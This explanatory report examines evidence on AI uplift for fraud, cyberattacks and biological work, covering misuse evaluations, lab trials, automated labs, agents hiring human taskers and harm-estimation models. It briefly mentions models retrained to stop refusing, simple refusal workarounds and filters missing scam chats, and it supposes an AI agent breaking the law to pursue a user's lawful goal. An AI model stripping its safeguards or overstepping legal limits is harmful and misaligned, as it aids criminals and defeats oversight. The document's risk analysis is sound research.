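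Each test put 12 fixed prompts to a model in sequence, two for each of six stages: planning, gathering information about targets, falsifying identities or documents, engaging the victim, evading detection and scaling up. Some versions stated a criminal purpose and others gave an innocent pretext. The researchers tested 14 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral, Meta and xAI, including two "uncensored" open-weight models retrained to stop refusing requests. They checked another model's grades against those of human experts, then used that model to grade the answers from 1 to 6.

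Of the 20,088 results, 88.5% scored 1 or 2 for usability, meaning that the model refused or gave only generic information. Only 5.6% scored 4 or more, meaning that a fraudster could use the material immediately. Among the uncensored models, that share was 22.5%. An innocent pretext raised the usability score by 0.86 points on average, while the user's apparent skill, from novice to member of a skilled group, made very little difference.

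Mai and colleagues also graded whether the answers gave more information than a web search, and 67.5% did not. They relied on experts' judgement of what a search would find rather than running one. A lot of advice was certainly available already. *Understanding eWhoring* (Hutchings and Pastrana, 2019), a study of fraudsters who pose as someone else in paid online sexual encounters, found 297 tutorial threads on a single forum, although users complained that some were false.

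The low scores mostly reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the highest predicted usability score, and larger or newer models didn't consistently do better. The newest models in the test date from 2025, so the scores don't show what a current model would provide if its safeguards failed. The researchers also tried only simple ways of getting round refusals.

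This result and the romance-baiting trial are compatible because they concern different obstacles. Mai and colleagues measured whether AI supplies knowledge, which the compounds already had from playbooks and weeks of training. The compounds needed cheap labour. A worker who wants a friendly message translated into Spanish doesn't have to mention fraud, so little in the request would prompt a model's refusal. Gressel and colleagues ran three companies' content filters on 250 artificial romance-baiting conversations, and none of the filters correctly flagged any of them. One filter had caught nearly all of a set of tax scams, which use threats and urgency.

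### Getting the money out

None of the six stages in the AISI evaluation covers moving the money, although the Australian review found that money mules are a common element of different frauds. Leukfeldt and colleagues call spending stolen money safely a major bottleneck. Phishing groups generally need mules in the victim's country, because banks watch for unusual transfers and may stop a payment abroad. An AI agent that writes fluent Portuguese can find victims in Portugal, but the attackers would generally still need mules with bank accounts there.

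Cryptocurrency lets a group use fewer mules, but it brings other difficulties. Offenders usually want at least part of the proceeds in cash. Transactions leave a public record, the larger exchanges ask customers for identification, and private exchangers who don't ask for it charge a high commission. These findings come from cases in the 2010s. The bottleneck evidently doesn't stop a large syndicate, since Gressel and colleagues cite an estimate that scam-linked accounts laundered more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency over four years.

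AI may weaken this stage indirectly. Groups recruit some mules by chatting to them on Telegram and Snapchat, and an AI agent that can win a stranger's trust in a week could probably do some of that recruiting. Criminals can also replace a mule with a payment account in someone else's name, if they can get past the identity check. At least three-quarters of the 34 insiders said that their compounds used face-swapping software in short video calls to reassure victims. A bank may be harder to fool than someone who wants to believe, and neither Gressel and colleagues nor Mai and colleagues tested whether AI can fool one. Mai and colleagues note that forged documents account for 30% of false applications for bank accounts, but their study used only text, and forging a document mostly means producing images.

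The insiders said that syndicates left the final extraction and the laundering to senior staff because one mistake there could waste weeks of work. This explains why the syndicates were cautious, but it doesn't prove that AI couldn't do the job.

If AI lowers the cost of talking to targets but accounts for moving money remain scarce, fraudsters' profits may grow more than the number of victims. Suppose the gang in the invented example can move only four victims' money. The plausible email would bring in a fifth victim whose money the gang couldn't move, so it keeps sending the absurd one. AI still raises its profit from $2,120 to $7,980 without adding a victim. The gang could then spend some of the extra $5,860 on recruiting more mules.

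## How far does hands-on work still hold attackers back?

Hackers and fraudsters do most of their work on computers, where an AI agent can act directly. Other attacks require someone to build, handle or carry something. An AI system can describe that work, but a description often isn't enough. Much practical skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and find hard to write down. Most cyclists, for example, can't explain how they stay upright, and an explanation alone wouldn't teach someone to ride.

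Scientists also struggle to reproduce hands-on work from written instructions. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None succeeded from written sources alone. The ones that got a laser working had been in contact with people who already had one. Written sources weren't enough partly because even those people didn't know which details mattered.

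Tacit knowledge is a natural obstacle for attackers because it takes time to acquire and usually requires a teacher, who may wonder why they want to learn it.

### Weapons programmes that had money and scientists

Some of the best evidence that hands-on skill is an obstacle comes from weapons programmes that had almost everything else they needed. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley compared several state programmes, including those of the Soviet Union and the United States, and drew on interviews with scientists who had worked in them. She found that money, equipment and documents did not guarantee results. The necessary skill belonged to teams more than to individuals, and managers could destroy it by breaking up a team or keeping its members apart for secrecy.

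The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had wealth, science graduates and its own buildings. It killed people with chemical weapons in 1994 and 1995, but its biological programme failed. Richard Danzig and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, studied the chemical and biological programmes and interviewed imprisoned members. They found that the cult's authoritarian structure made projects easy to start and fund, but distorted its judgement of whether they were working. They also warned against taking comfort from the cult's failures, since a group that keeps trying may eventually succeed.

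AI might let a smaller group attempt the same work, with fewer people to manage and keep quiet, although it can't make a cult leader welcome bad news. Some of the obstacles in the historical record were problems of large, secret organisations, so the record is less reassuring about AI than it seems.

### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, an American research non-profit, tested whether AI helps beginners do laboratory work (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). It recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

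The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five ordinary tasks that require skills with both good and bad uses, and they had to choose their own methods and materials. The scientists who checked the results didn't know which participants had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

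The trial had only nine successes in total, so it couldn't rule out a moderate benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculated that a trial with so few finishers would have only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The other results lean slightly in AI's favour. The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The widest gap was 69% against 55%, on a task the AI group also completed about six days sooner. That difference in success rates narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and on 21 of those steps, more people succeeded in the AI group than in the other group. A model that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose that analysis after seeing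 the data, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Within the trial's AI group, people who used the models more did no better on the one task with enough successes to check. Two-fifths of the group never uploaded a photograph, although the models could interpret pictures. The group rated the models as less helpful in the eighth week than in the second, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model, which makes sense if the knowledge they lacked was the kind people pick up by watching.

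A real attacker would face obstacles that Active Site removed. Participants had a laboratory, supplies and paid time, and they didn't have to hide their work or join the tasks into one project. But they had only eight weeks, and they couldn't study at home or ask another person for help.

### Do the results understate current AI?

The models in the trial are now well over a year old, and developers released new ones even while it was running. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a post by one of the trial's co-authors on this mismatch between the speed of trials and the speed of model releases. The trial cost $1.9 million and occupied four people for more than a year, whereas a company may have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The co-author proposes running such trials perhaps twice a year, but suggests that they could underestimate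 what AI makes possible outside the laboratory, because users take time to learn to work with a new model and other developers take months to build tools around it.

*Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a joint analysis by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations. It focused on a task that began with a choice people could make entirely at a computer. The trial had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them completed the task, so poor hands-on skills seemed to be the problem.

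But many of the 56 had asked for both right and wrong materials, and then used the wrong ones. By the new count, 29 people started the practical work with a plan that could have succeeded. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the 21% that the original count implies. In many cases the models had given bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. They also handle badly written questions better.

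Correct advice would probably not have raised everyone to 41%. The people who chose well despite poor advice may have been more careful or more able, and so better at the practical work too. The reanalysis does show that the trial measured two obstacles, bad advice and lack of hands-on experience, and that bad advice has since become a smaller obstacle.

AI makes a large difference when a task involves no hands-on work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on biology problems solvable at a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 4.16, though they still got most answers wrong.

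Findings on physical work from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) are less reassuring than Active Site's main result. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, says that in internal studies, novices with access to a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. AISI gave no success rates and no figures for a comparison group, so it is unclear how many of these novices would have succeeded without AI. Persistent novices may also have both asked more questions and done better work, which could explain the correlation even if the model didn't help.

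A clear improvement in laboratory skill might not increase harm by the same factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They judged that people would be twice as likely to cause a disease outbreak if that happened. This judgement implies that they thought other obstacles would still stop many attempts.

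### Laboratories that run themselves

An automated laboratory could let a novice run experiments without hands-on skill. Some of these laboratories already work well within narrow limits. At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix powders, bake them and test the resulting materials through the night, while an AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiment. Sisson (2026), in *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed*, reports that the lab runs experiments roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Early on, staff had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could switch it on. The robots still can't always recover when a rack jams or a sample spills, and a graduate student then gets an alert.

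The A-Lab also shows why fast experiments still need people to check them. Its operators reported in 2023 that it had made dozens of new materials in days, then had to correct their paper after other researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

In biology, AutoDNA, a system at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, accepts requests in everyday language, and AI agents plan the experiment and run the instruments. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) reports that people built and configured the laboratory, prepared and restocked its supplies, dealt with some equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. The demonstrations did not involve cells or animals. Turner's main point is that the system still depends on human expertise, but the person making the request no longer has to supply it.

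Until now, someone without the tacit knowledge for an experiment had to acquire it or recruit somebody who had it. An automated laboratory makes its owner's skill available to anyone the owner admits, so preventing misuse depends heavily on whom the owner admits and whether anyone examines their requests. A laboratory can be very good at preventing spills without checking what an experiment is for. Turner notes that the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks has questioned whether AutoDNA has enough human oversight.

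Universities, national laboratories and companies control most of this equipment. Anthropic opened its own AI-powered biology laboratory in September 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*). Cloud laboratories are more open, because they sell remote access. Under an official American definition, they are highly automated laboratories with a wide range of equipment that customers operate by sending instructions through software. SIPRI (2025), a Swedish institute that studies arms control, warns that cloud laboratories make export controls difficult to apply. Such controls work best on equipment that crosses a border, but customers can use a cloud laboratory's equipment from another country without moving it.

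The danger from cloud laboratories is easy to exaggerate. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people have overstated how many exist, and that false alarms could alienate the allies biosecurity needs. If there are only a few, they would also be easier to supervise, since a few operators could examine most requests, much as DNA suppliers screen orders.

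Existing automated laboratories can also be prohibitively expensive and handle mostly some kinds of chemistry, James Zou, who builds virtual laboratories at Stanford University, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. Hall also describes a September 2026 survey of 637 scientists by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments, and 41% said their backlog of untested ideas had grown. The survey may over-represent keen users of AI. But if well-funded scientists with strong reasons to automate their experiments have not managed it, an attacker working in secret probably can't either.

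Besides running the machines, somebody has to decide what to try after a disappointing result. *LabBench*, a test from the company Gamow Labs, measures how well AI agents choose a laboratory's next step from the records that a real laboratory had at the time (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but seldom chose the right next one. A one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge but had failed to apply it, so this weakness may not last. The scoring also depends on what the laboratory actually decided, and another choice might sometimes have been reasonable.

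Sequitur Research used a simulation to test how much of a whole project a model can carry out. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of the test, in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to plan several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms, operate the instruments and recover from mistakes without further guidance. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for what result would be concerning.

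### Drones and robots

Criminals already have one kind of robot that needs no laboratory, the consumer drone. Drones became easy to fly because their makers added stabilisation and satellite navigation for photographers and hobbyists. A wall or a river is much less of an obstacle to someone who can fly a parcel over it. As with the lighter televisions of the 1960s, which were easier to steal, an improvement that most buyers wanted also made crime easier.

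Criminals already use drones for some hands-on work, most clearly in smuggling. In January 2025 Charlie Taylor, the chief inspector of prisons for England and Wales, said that drone deliveries of drugs and weapons to two high-security prisons had become a threat to national security. Mexican drug cartels have dropped explosives from drones on rivals and on the security forces. In 2018, attackers flew drones carrying explosives towards Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, during a military parade, injuring several soldiers but not him. A person flies the drone in most such cases, so they show what cheap machines have done for criminals even without AI.

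Europol, the European Union's police agency, looked further ahead in *The Unmanned Future(s)*, a report of December 2025 on what drones and robots will mean for policing. It imagines the police in 2035 dealing with drones that help in thefts and hackers who take over care robots in hospitals. Europol presents these as scenarios to prepare for, not forecasts. Some of them don't require criminals to own a robot at all. If hospitals and households fill up with machines that can move and lift, an intruder who gets into the software gains a physical presence that somebody else has paid for. (Rules that make drones identify themselves give the police some help with machines in the air, but none with those indoors.)

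General-purpose robots that could do skilled manual work are much less advanced. *LabVLA* (2026) describes an AI model that controls a laboratory robot using camera images and written instructions. Its developers acknowledge a substantial gap between their test scores and the reliability needed for real experiments, where equipment drifts out of adjustment, materials vary, and failures occur that the tests didn't cover. For now, they write, a person still "picks up the pipette, sets the heater, and watches for the color change".

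The A-Lab's robots do better because people designed the room around them. Someone who wanted to use a robot in a garage or a rented flat would have to build such a room or find a robot that could work without one. This limit of today's robots isn't permanent, but better chatbots alone won't remove it.

### Agents that hire people

An AI agent can also hire people to do physical work. Krook (2026) argues in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that agents can therefore take part in physical crimes without advanced robots, contrary to what researchers have assumed. An agent with a user's payment details can post a job on an ordinary freelance website, send the worker instructions and pay on completion. The worker, whom Krook calls a tasker, may not know that the job is part of a crime.

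One website, RentAHuman, exists so that AI agents can hire people. The jobs Krook found there include taking photographs, attending meetings and tasting food. One job was to meet an agent's user outside a club in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 on 13 February 2026 and hand him a cold Pepsi. Krook describes the site as opaque, and some users call it a scam, so it shows that agents hiring people is technically possible but not that it works reliably.

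Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, mentions an AI agent that had bought illegal goods online by 2015, years before today's chatbots. Gangs already recruit people online, often teenagers, to carry out attacks for money. Europol calls this violence as a service and set up a taskforce against it in April 2025. An AI agent could do this recruiting, much as it might recruit some of a fraudster's money mules.

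Krook's main concern is who would be guilty. Under the innocent agent principle, someone who unknowingly carries out another person's crime is not responsible for it, and the person who arranged it is. If an AI agent arranged the crime, no one could be held responsible as the arranger, because software cannot have criminal intent. The problem is greatest when a user gave the agent a lawful goal and it broke the law to achieve it. It is much easier to assign guilt when the user asked for the crime, provided the police can find them.

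To close the gap, Krook proposes holding users and taskers liable without proof of intent (strict liability) where the risk is common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards would be a separate offence, and developers would be liable for some public harms. Strict liability could be harsh on a tasker who accepted an ordinary-looking errand for a few dollars, but it might also make taskers ask more questions, which would restore some of the protection that reluctant accomplices used to provide.

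Hiring a tasker creates a potential witness and a payment record, but someone who has seen only one harmless part of the work has little to report. The platform is better placed to notice a pattern, because it can see all the jobs that one account has posted. Hiring strangers to run errands also doesn't supply the practised skill that Active Site's novices lacked, and a specialist who has that skill is more likely to recognise what the work is for.

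## If AI makes one step easier, how much more harm follows?

An attack usually requires several steps, and failing at one can end it. AI may give a novice a correct laboratory plan that he can't carry out, or help a fraudster persuade a victim whose money he can't collect. The harm AI adds by easing one step depends on how often that step used to stop attackers and on which obstacles remain.

A simple formula keeps track of this:

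harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that every step succeeds × damage per success

The number of attackers times the average number of attempts each one makes gives the number of attacks. Multiplying that by the chance of success gives the number that succeed, and multiplying again by the average damage per successful attack gives the total harm, in money or casualties.

### One hard step among four

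Suppose an attack has four steps, and attackers who reach each step have a 0.5, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5 chance, respectively, of completing it. The chance of completing the whole attack is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.04. If 100 attackers each try ten times a year, and each success costs the victim $50,000, then 40 attacks succeed and cause $2 million of harm a year.

| What changes | Chance of completing the attack | Successes a year | Harm a year |
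|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.04 | 40 | $2 million |
| The 0.8 step becomes certain | 0.05 | 50 | $2.5 million |
| Attackers make twice as many attempts | 0.04 | 80 | $4 million |
| The 0.2 step rises to 0.8 | 0.16 | 160 | $8 million |
| The 0.2 step rises to 0.8 and attempts double | 0.16 | 320 | $16 million |

Raising a step's chance of success from p to q multiplies the harm by q/p. Since q can't exceed 1, improving a single step can multiply the harm by at most 1/p. Making the step that already worked 80% of the time succeed every time would add only 25% to the harm, while doing the same for the step that worked 20% of the time could multiply the harm by five.

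Once the 0.2 step has risen to 0.8, the hardest steps left are the two with a chance of 0.5. Making one of those certain would double the harm again, to $16 million, even if the number of attempts stayed the same. Further improvement at the step AI has already eased could increase the harm by at most a quarter. A developer checking whether a new model is more dangerous therefore needs to test it on the step that is now hardest, which may not be the one that worried people a year ago.

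### Where multiplication misleads

Multiplying the average success rates for each step can give the wrong answer when attackers differ widely in skill. Suppose half of the people attempting a two-step attack are experts, who pass each step nine times in ten, and half are novices, who pass each step one time in ten. The average success rate at each step is 0.5, so multiplying the averages gives 0.25, but 41% of attempts succeed, nearly all of them by experts. Modellers can avoid this mistake by using the second step's success rate among people who passed the first. Here that rate is 0.82, and 0.5 × 0.82 gives the correct 0.41.

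But the 0.82 no longer holds when AI changes who gets through the first step. If AI raises novices' success rate to 0.9 at that step only, nine in ten attempts pass it, and the formula predicts an overall success rate of 0.9 × 0.82, or about 74%. The true figure is 45%, because the extra people who reach the second step are novices, who still nearly always fail there. If an AI agent raised novices to 0.9 at both steps, the overall success rate would be 81%. So help with a single step can add much less harm than the formula predicts, and tests of single steps can greatly understate the harm added by help with the whole attack.

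Attackers can also retry a failed step. If each try has a 20% chance of success, three independent tries give a 49% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.8³). AI that makes retrying easier can therefore improve an attacker's odds at the hardest step without making any single try more likely to work. But real tries are rarely independent, because a well-secured system may resist all of them for the same reason, and each failure gives defenders another chance to notice.

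Some steps have more than one route through them. An intruder may get into a network by deceiving an employee or by exploiting a flaw in its software. If those routes work with chances a and b, and he can try both, his chance of getting in is:

1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

If an intruder can try two independent routes, with chances of success of 0.2 and 0.3, the chance that at least one works is 0.44. A model that includes only the better route would give 0.3, which understates the risk. It would also overstate how much a defender gains by closing that route, since the intruder could still use the other.

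The four factors also affect one another. The fraud gang that could move only four victims' money gained nothing from persuading a fifth, so more attempts would not have produced more victims. Defenders also respond when attacks rise, as Hyundai and Kia eventually did with their software update. The formula leaves out these effects, so its result is best read as the harm that would follow if nobody reacted.

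### SaferAI's nine scenarios

In late 2025, the research organisation SaferAI put numbers into the formula for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). The attacks range from an amateur redirecting a company's invoice payments to a state's best hacking unit stealing weapons designs. The researchers broke each one into steps from MITRE's catalogue and assumed that an attack succeeds only if every step does.

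For each scenario, they first used past incidents and an expert's review to estimate the yearly cost if attackers got no useful help from AI. They then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had unrestricted use of AI that could solve problems of a given difficulty from two public hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench. They gave every estimate a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws random values from those ranges, to show how uncertain the final figure was.

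Preparation is hard to fit into this scheme. An attacker who hasn't chosen a target or built his tools doesn't launch an attack, so the researchers sometimes gave preparation a success rate of 100% and accounted for its difficulty by assuming fewer attempts. The demanding early stages in Google DeepMind's survey would mostly work this way. Making them easier would lead to more attacks, even if each attack was no more likely to succeed.

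Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized companies. SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They gave their estimates privately, discussed one another's reasons in a workshop, and then estimated again. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts with different backgrounds, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible figures.

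In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected harm in the models was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI. The increase was largest for amateur phishing. Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts' rationale was that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But Murray and colleagues attribute part of the fall to their method. The no-AI estimates allowed for a small chance of very large losses, while the simulated experts tended to give narrower, more even ranges, which lowered the average. The two decreases are therefore weak evidence that AI made attackers less effective.

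The researchers also divided the credit for each change among the four factors by comparing the logarithms of their increases. If the number of attackers doubled and the chance of success quadrupled, for example, the chance of success would get two-thirds of the credit, because quadrupling is doubling twice. No single factor was the main cause in every scenario. The number of attempts per attacker was never the main cause, because the simulated experts predicted that fear of the police or lack of equipment would hold attackers back.

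It is hard to judge how far to trust the simulated experts, because they can be compared with people only in the ransomware scenario. Their estimates of the chance that a given step would succeed were within 6% of the human estimates on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the cost of an attack, were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps compound when the estimates are multiplied together, so the increase in total harm that the human experts expected could be more than ten times as large as the simulated experts' figure. If Claude was equally cautious in the other eight scenarios, they understate the effect of AI. The human estimates are not a firm standard either. One expert's figure for attackers with AI was a third of the figure without AI, which the expert had apparently overlooked.

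The simulated and human experts also differed on network segmentation, the practice of dividing a network so that an intruder in one part can't easily reach the rest. The experts simulated by a language model agreed that AI could not overcome this barrier, however capable it became. The human experts reached no such agreement, and their estimates for moving through a network varied widely. Some doubted that AI would do better than skilled people already do, while others thought that automating hours of trial and error could help a great deal. When discussing recovery costs, some also pointed out that most companies of the size in the scenario do little to divide their networks.

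The human experts suggested a different obstacle that AI might not remove. A criminal who wants to work with an established ransomware group must first be accepted, and one group, LockBit, asked for a one-bitcoin deposit. Some experts replied that newcomers could work alone with old, freely available ransomware. Others doubted that victims would take an unknown name seriously enough to pay.

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions for now. They think the models are more useful for comparing risks and for showing experts where they disagree. They also assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of AI and that defenders do nothing new in response. Because the models describe what attackers could do with AI, finding out how many are doing it requires separate research.

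### Two figures for one chance of success

AI companies publish thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger protections, but each company words its thresholds differently. To compare them, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) converts the cyberattack thresholds into expected harm per year. Its formula is nearly the same as SaferAI's, except that it combines attackers and attempts into a single number of attacks.

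They start from an outside estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten types of attack so that the parts add up to the total. For phishing that steals people's account details, they assume 80 million attempts a year, a success rate of 10% and a loss of $10,000 each time. They then assume that a publicly available model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add 20% more attempts, and that 12% of the extra ones would succeed:

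80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

Across all ten types, the extra harm comes to $67.9 billion a year. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of the inputs themselves to illustrate the method. The total includes only harm from extra attempts. If existing phishers also used the model and their success rate rose from 10% to 12%, that alone would add another $16 billion.

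The paper gives two estimates of the chance that criminals succeed in taking over a company's whole network. Multiplying the chances of success at each step gives 0.084. The UK AI Security Institute's tests give 0.60, because Mythos Preview completed the institute's first simulated network in six of ten attempts. Anterola and colleagues describe both as estimates of the same quantity and note that they differ about sevenfold, but do not resolve the difference.

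The two figures probably don't measure the same thing. This is the multiplication behind the smaller one:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

Five of those seven numbers match those Murray and colleagues give for ransomware criminals working without AI. The 0.084 therefore seems to apply to people attacking real companies, some of which have working defences. The 0.60 applies to an AI model attacking a simulated network that nobody was defending, after someone had given it a way in.

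Leaving out the step of getting in raises the smaller figure only to 0.14. Chance doesn't explain the rest of the gap either. Ten attempts are few, but six successes are compatible with a true rate of about 26% to 88%, and even the low end is above 0.14. The remaining gap comes from some mixture of the AI's ability, the lack of defenders, and the difference between holding a company to ransom and taking control of its network. Testing human attackers of ordinary criminal skill on the same simulated network would help to separate these causes.

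The disagreement changes the total extra harm by less than a quarter. Anterola and colleagues use 0.60, which gives $67.9 billion, while 0.084 would give about $52.4 billion. The difference is limited because 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from simpler attacks, such as phishing, invoice fraud and ransomware against small firms. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that this share depends on how they chose to divide the $500 billion. It also depends on their assumption that AI doesn't help defenders. If defensive AI cancelled half of the extra harm from simple attacks, the total would drop from $67.9 billion to $43.1 billion.

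Because these inputs are so uncertain, the researchers base their lowest proposed threshold on whether a model can complete the institute's first network within a fixed budget and number of attempts, rather than on the dollar figures. A model that can would need stronger protections. The researchers want the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero so that one lucky run can't trigger the threshold, but with the statistical method they name, a single success is enough. OpenAI's newest models have since beaten a much harder network in every run they completed, so this threshold does little to distinguish among today's leading models.

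Anterola and colleagues don't estimate the harm from biological weapons because they consider the evidence too thin. They argue that even a very large improvement in the steps that depend on information may not substantially raise the overall chance of success while the physical steps stay very hard. This is true in absolute terms, but the relative increase can still be large. Suppose AI raises the chance of completing the informational steps from 0.1 to 0.5, and the chance of completing everything else is 0.001. The overall chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000, which is still small, but the fivefold increase matters if a single success could kill thousands of people.

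### What criminals were saying about AI

Estimates of what attackers could do with AI need checking against what they have done with it. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) searched an archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 discussions that contained AI-related terms and began between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 10 December 2025. They used software to sort these by topic and analysed about 3,200 closely.

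The title refers to two possible futures. In the "Stand-Alone Complex", named after a science-fiction series, one person buys a ready-made AI system that does the work of a whole criminal gang. In "Vibercrime", the more modest future, coding assistants make it easier for newcomers to start and save everyone some work, but the business of cybercrime changes little.

Up to the end of 2025, even the modest version overstated the change. Hughes and colleagues found little evidence that AI had helped unskilled people past the technical barriers. Novices could already get ready-made attack scripts on the forums, and these served them better than code from a chatbot. Coding assistants mostly helped people who were already skilled, and who used them for ordinary programming.

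In terms of the four-step example, AI had improved a step that already worked most of the time. Hughes and colleagues think that a cybercrime business has more trouble with dull work such as administration, dealing with customers and turning the proceeds into usable money. They found almost no discussion of using AI agents for that work, and no market for such agents on these forums. They note that established criminal businesses might be using agents without advertising it.

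AI had caught on mainly in schemes that earn little per attempt, such as filling websites with generated text to collect advertising money, running social media bots, selling hastily made e-books and some romance scams. From 2024, people who ran advertising websites complained that their earnings were falling because the public had begun to ask chatbots instead of searching the web. They responded by using AI to produce even more pages. But these pages compete for the same readers, so doubling their number won't double the income. The formula would not capture this, because it treats the gain from each success as fixed.

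In a smaller study of a shorter period, *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) similarly judged that criminal use of AI was still at the "experimental curiosity stage". They analysed 163 discussions from 21 forums between January and July 2025, with help from Flare, a company that monitors such forums. The forums ranged from ones for beginners to ones that admit only vetted members.

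Much of the talk was about getting ordinary commercial models to help with crime, but about 18% of it expressed worries. Members doubted the quality of AI-written code, suspected that many AI tools advertised for criminals were scams, and assumed that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic were passing information to the police. These doubts are a form of friction that AI companies and dishonest sellers both helped create. Members seemed to find more promising uses for AI in fraud than in writing malicious software, which agrees with what Hughes and colleagues saw.

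Both studies measure what people say on forums. Dupont and colleagues note that people who find a profitable method have good reason to keep it private, and that some posters are undercover analysts. Hughes and colleagues chose to study the ordinary criminal underground rather than organised crime or state hackers. Such studies should detect a broad change in how forum members work, but they could easily miss a few capable groups that use AI agents and no longer post.

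### What governments counted in autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre announced a rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using cheap open models and illicitly resold access to commercial ones, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency said the attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen.

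Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). The daily rate rose roughly eightfold, from fewer than seven to about 52. Many of the breaches may have involved AI, but a breach report rarely proves what software the intruder used. The number of reports could also jump if one break-in at a supplier affected many of its customers, or if publicity about attacks led more organisations to check their systems.

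Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the year's total of recorded software flaws had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI, and says that the share of flaws attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At a steady share, the number of exploited flaws would still rise with the total.

If the total number of flaws doubles and attackers exploit the same share, the number they exploit doubles too. If the 1.4% applies to the flaws recorded in each year, attackers exploited about 1,400 of the 2026 flaws and fewer than 700 of those from 2025. If attackers could have handled only a fixed number of flaws, the share would have fallen by half. The percentage doesn't measure the number of attacks, though. Criminals may use one flaw against a single company or against thousands, and the figure excludes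 intruders who log in with stolen passwords.

Timing partly explains why the forums seemed quiet while regulators were busy. The discussions that Dupont and colleagues studied ended in July 2025, and the main sample in the vibercrime study ended that December. Anthropic's study of banned accounts ended in March 2026, a month before any model completed the AI Security Institute's first simulated network. The rise the British agency described began in September. Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to July 2026 and found that discussions mentioning Claude had increased rapidly early in the year. However, more talk about a product doesn't show that criminals were using it successfully.

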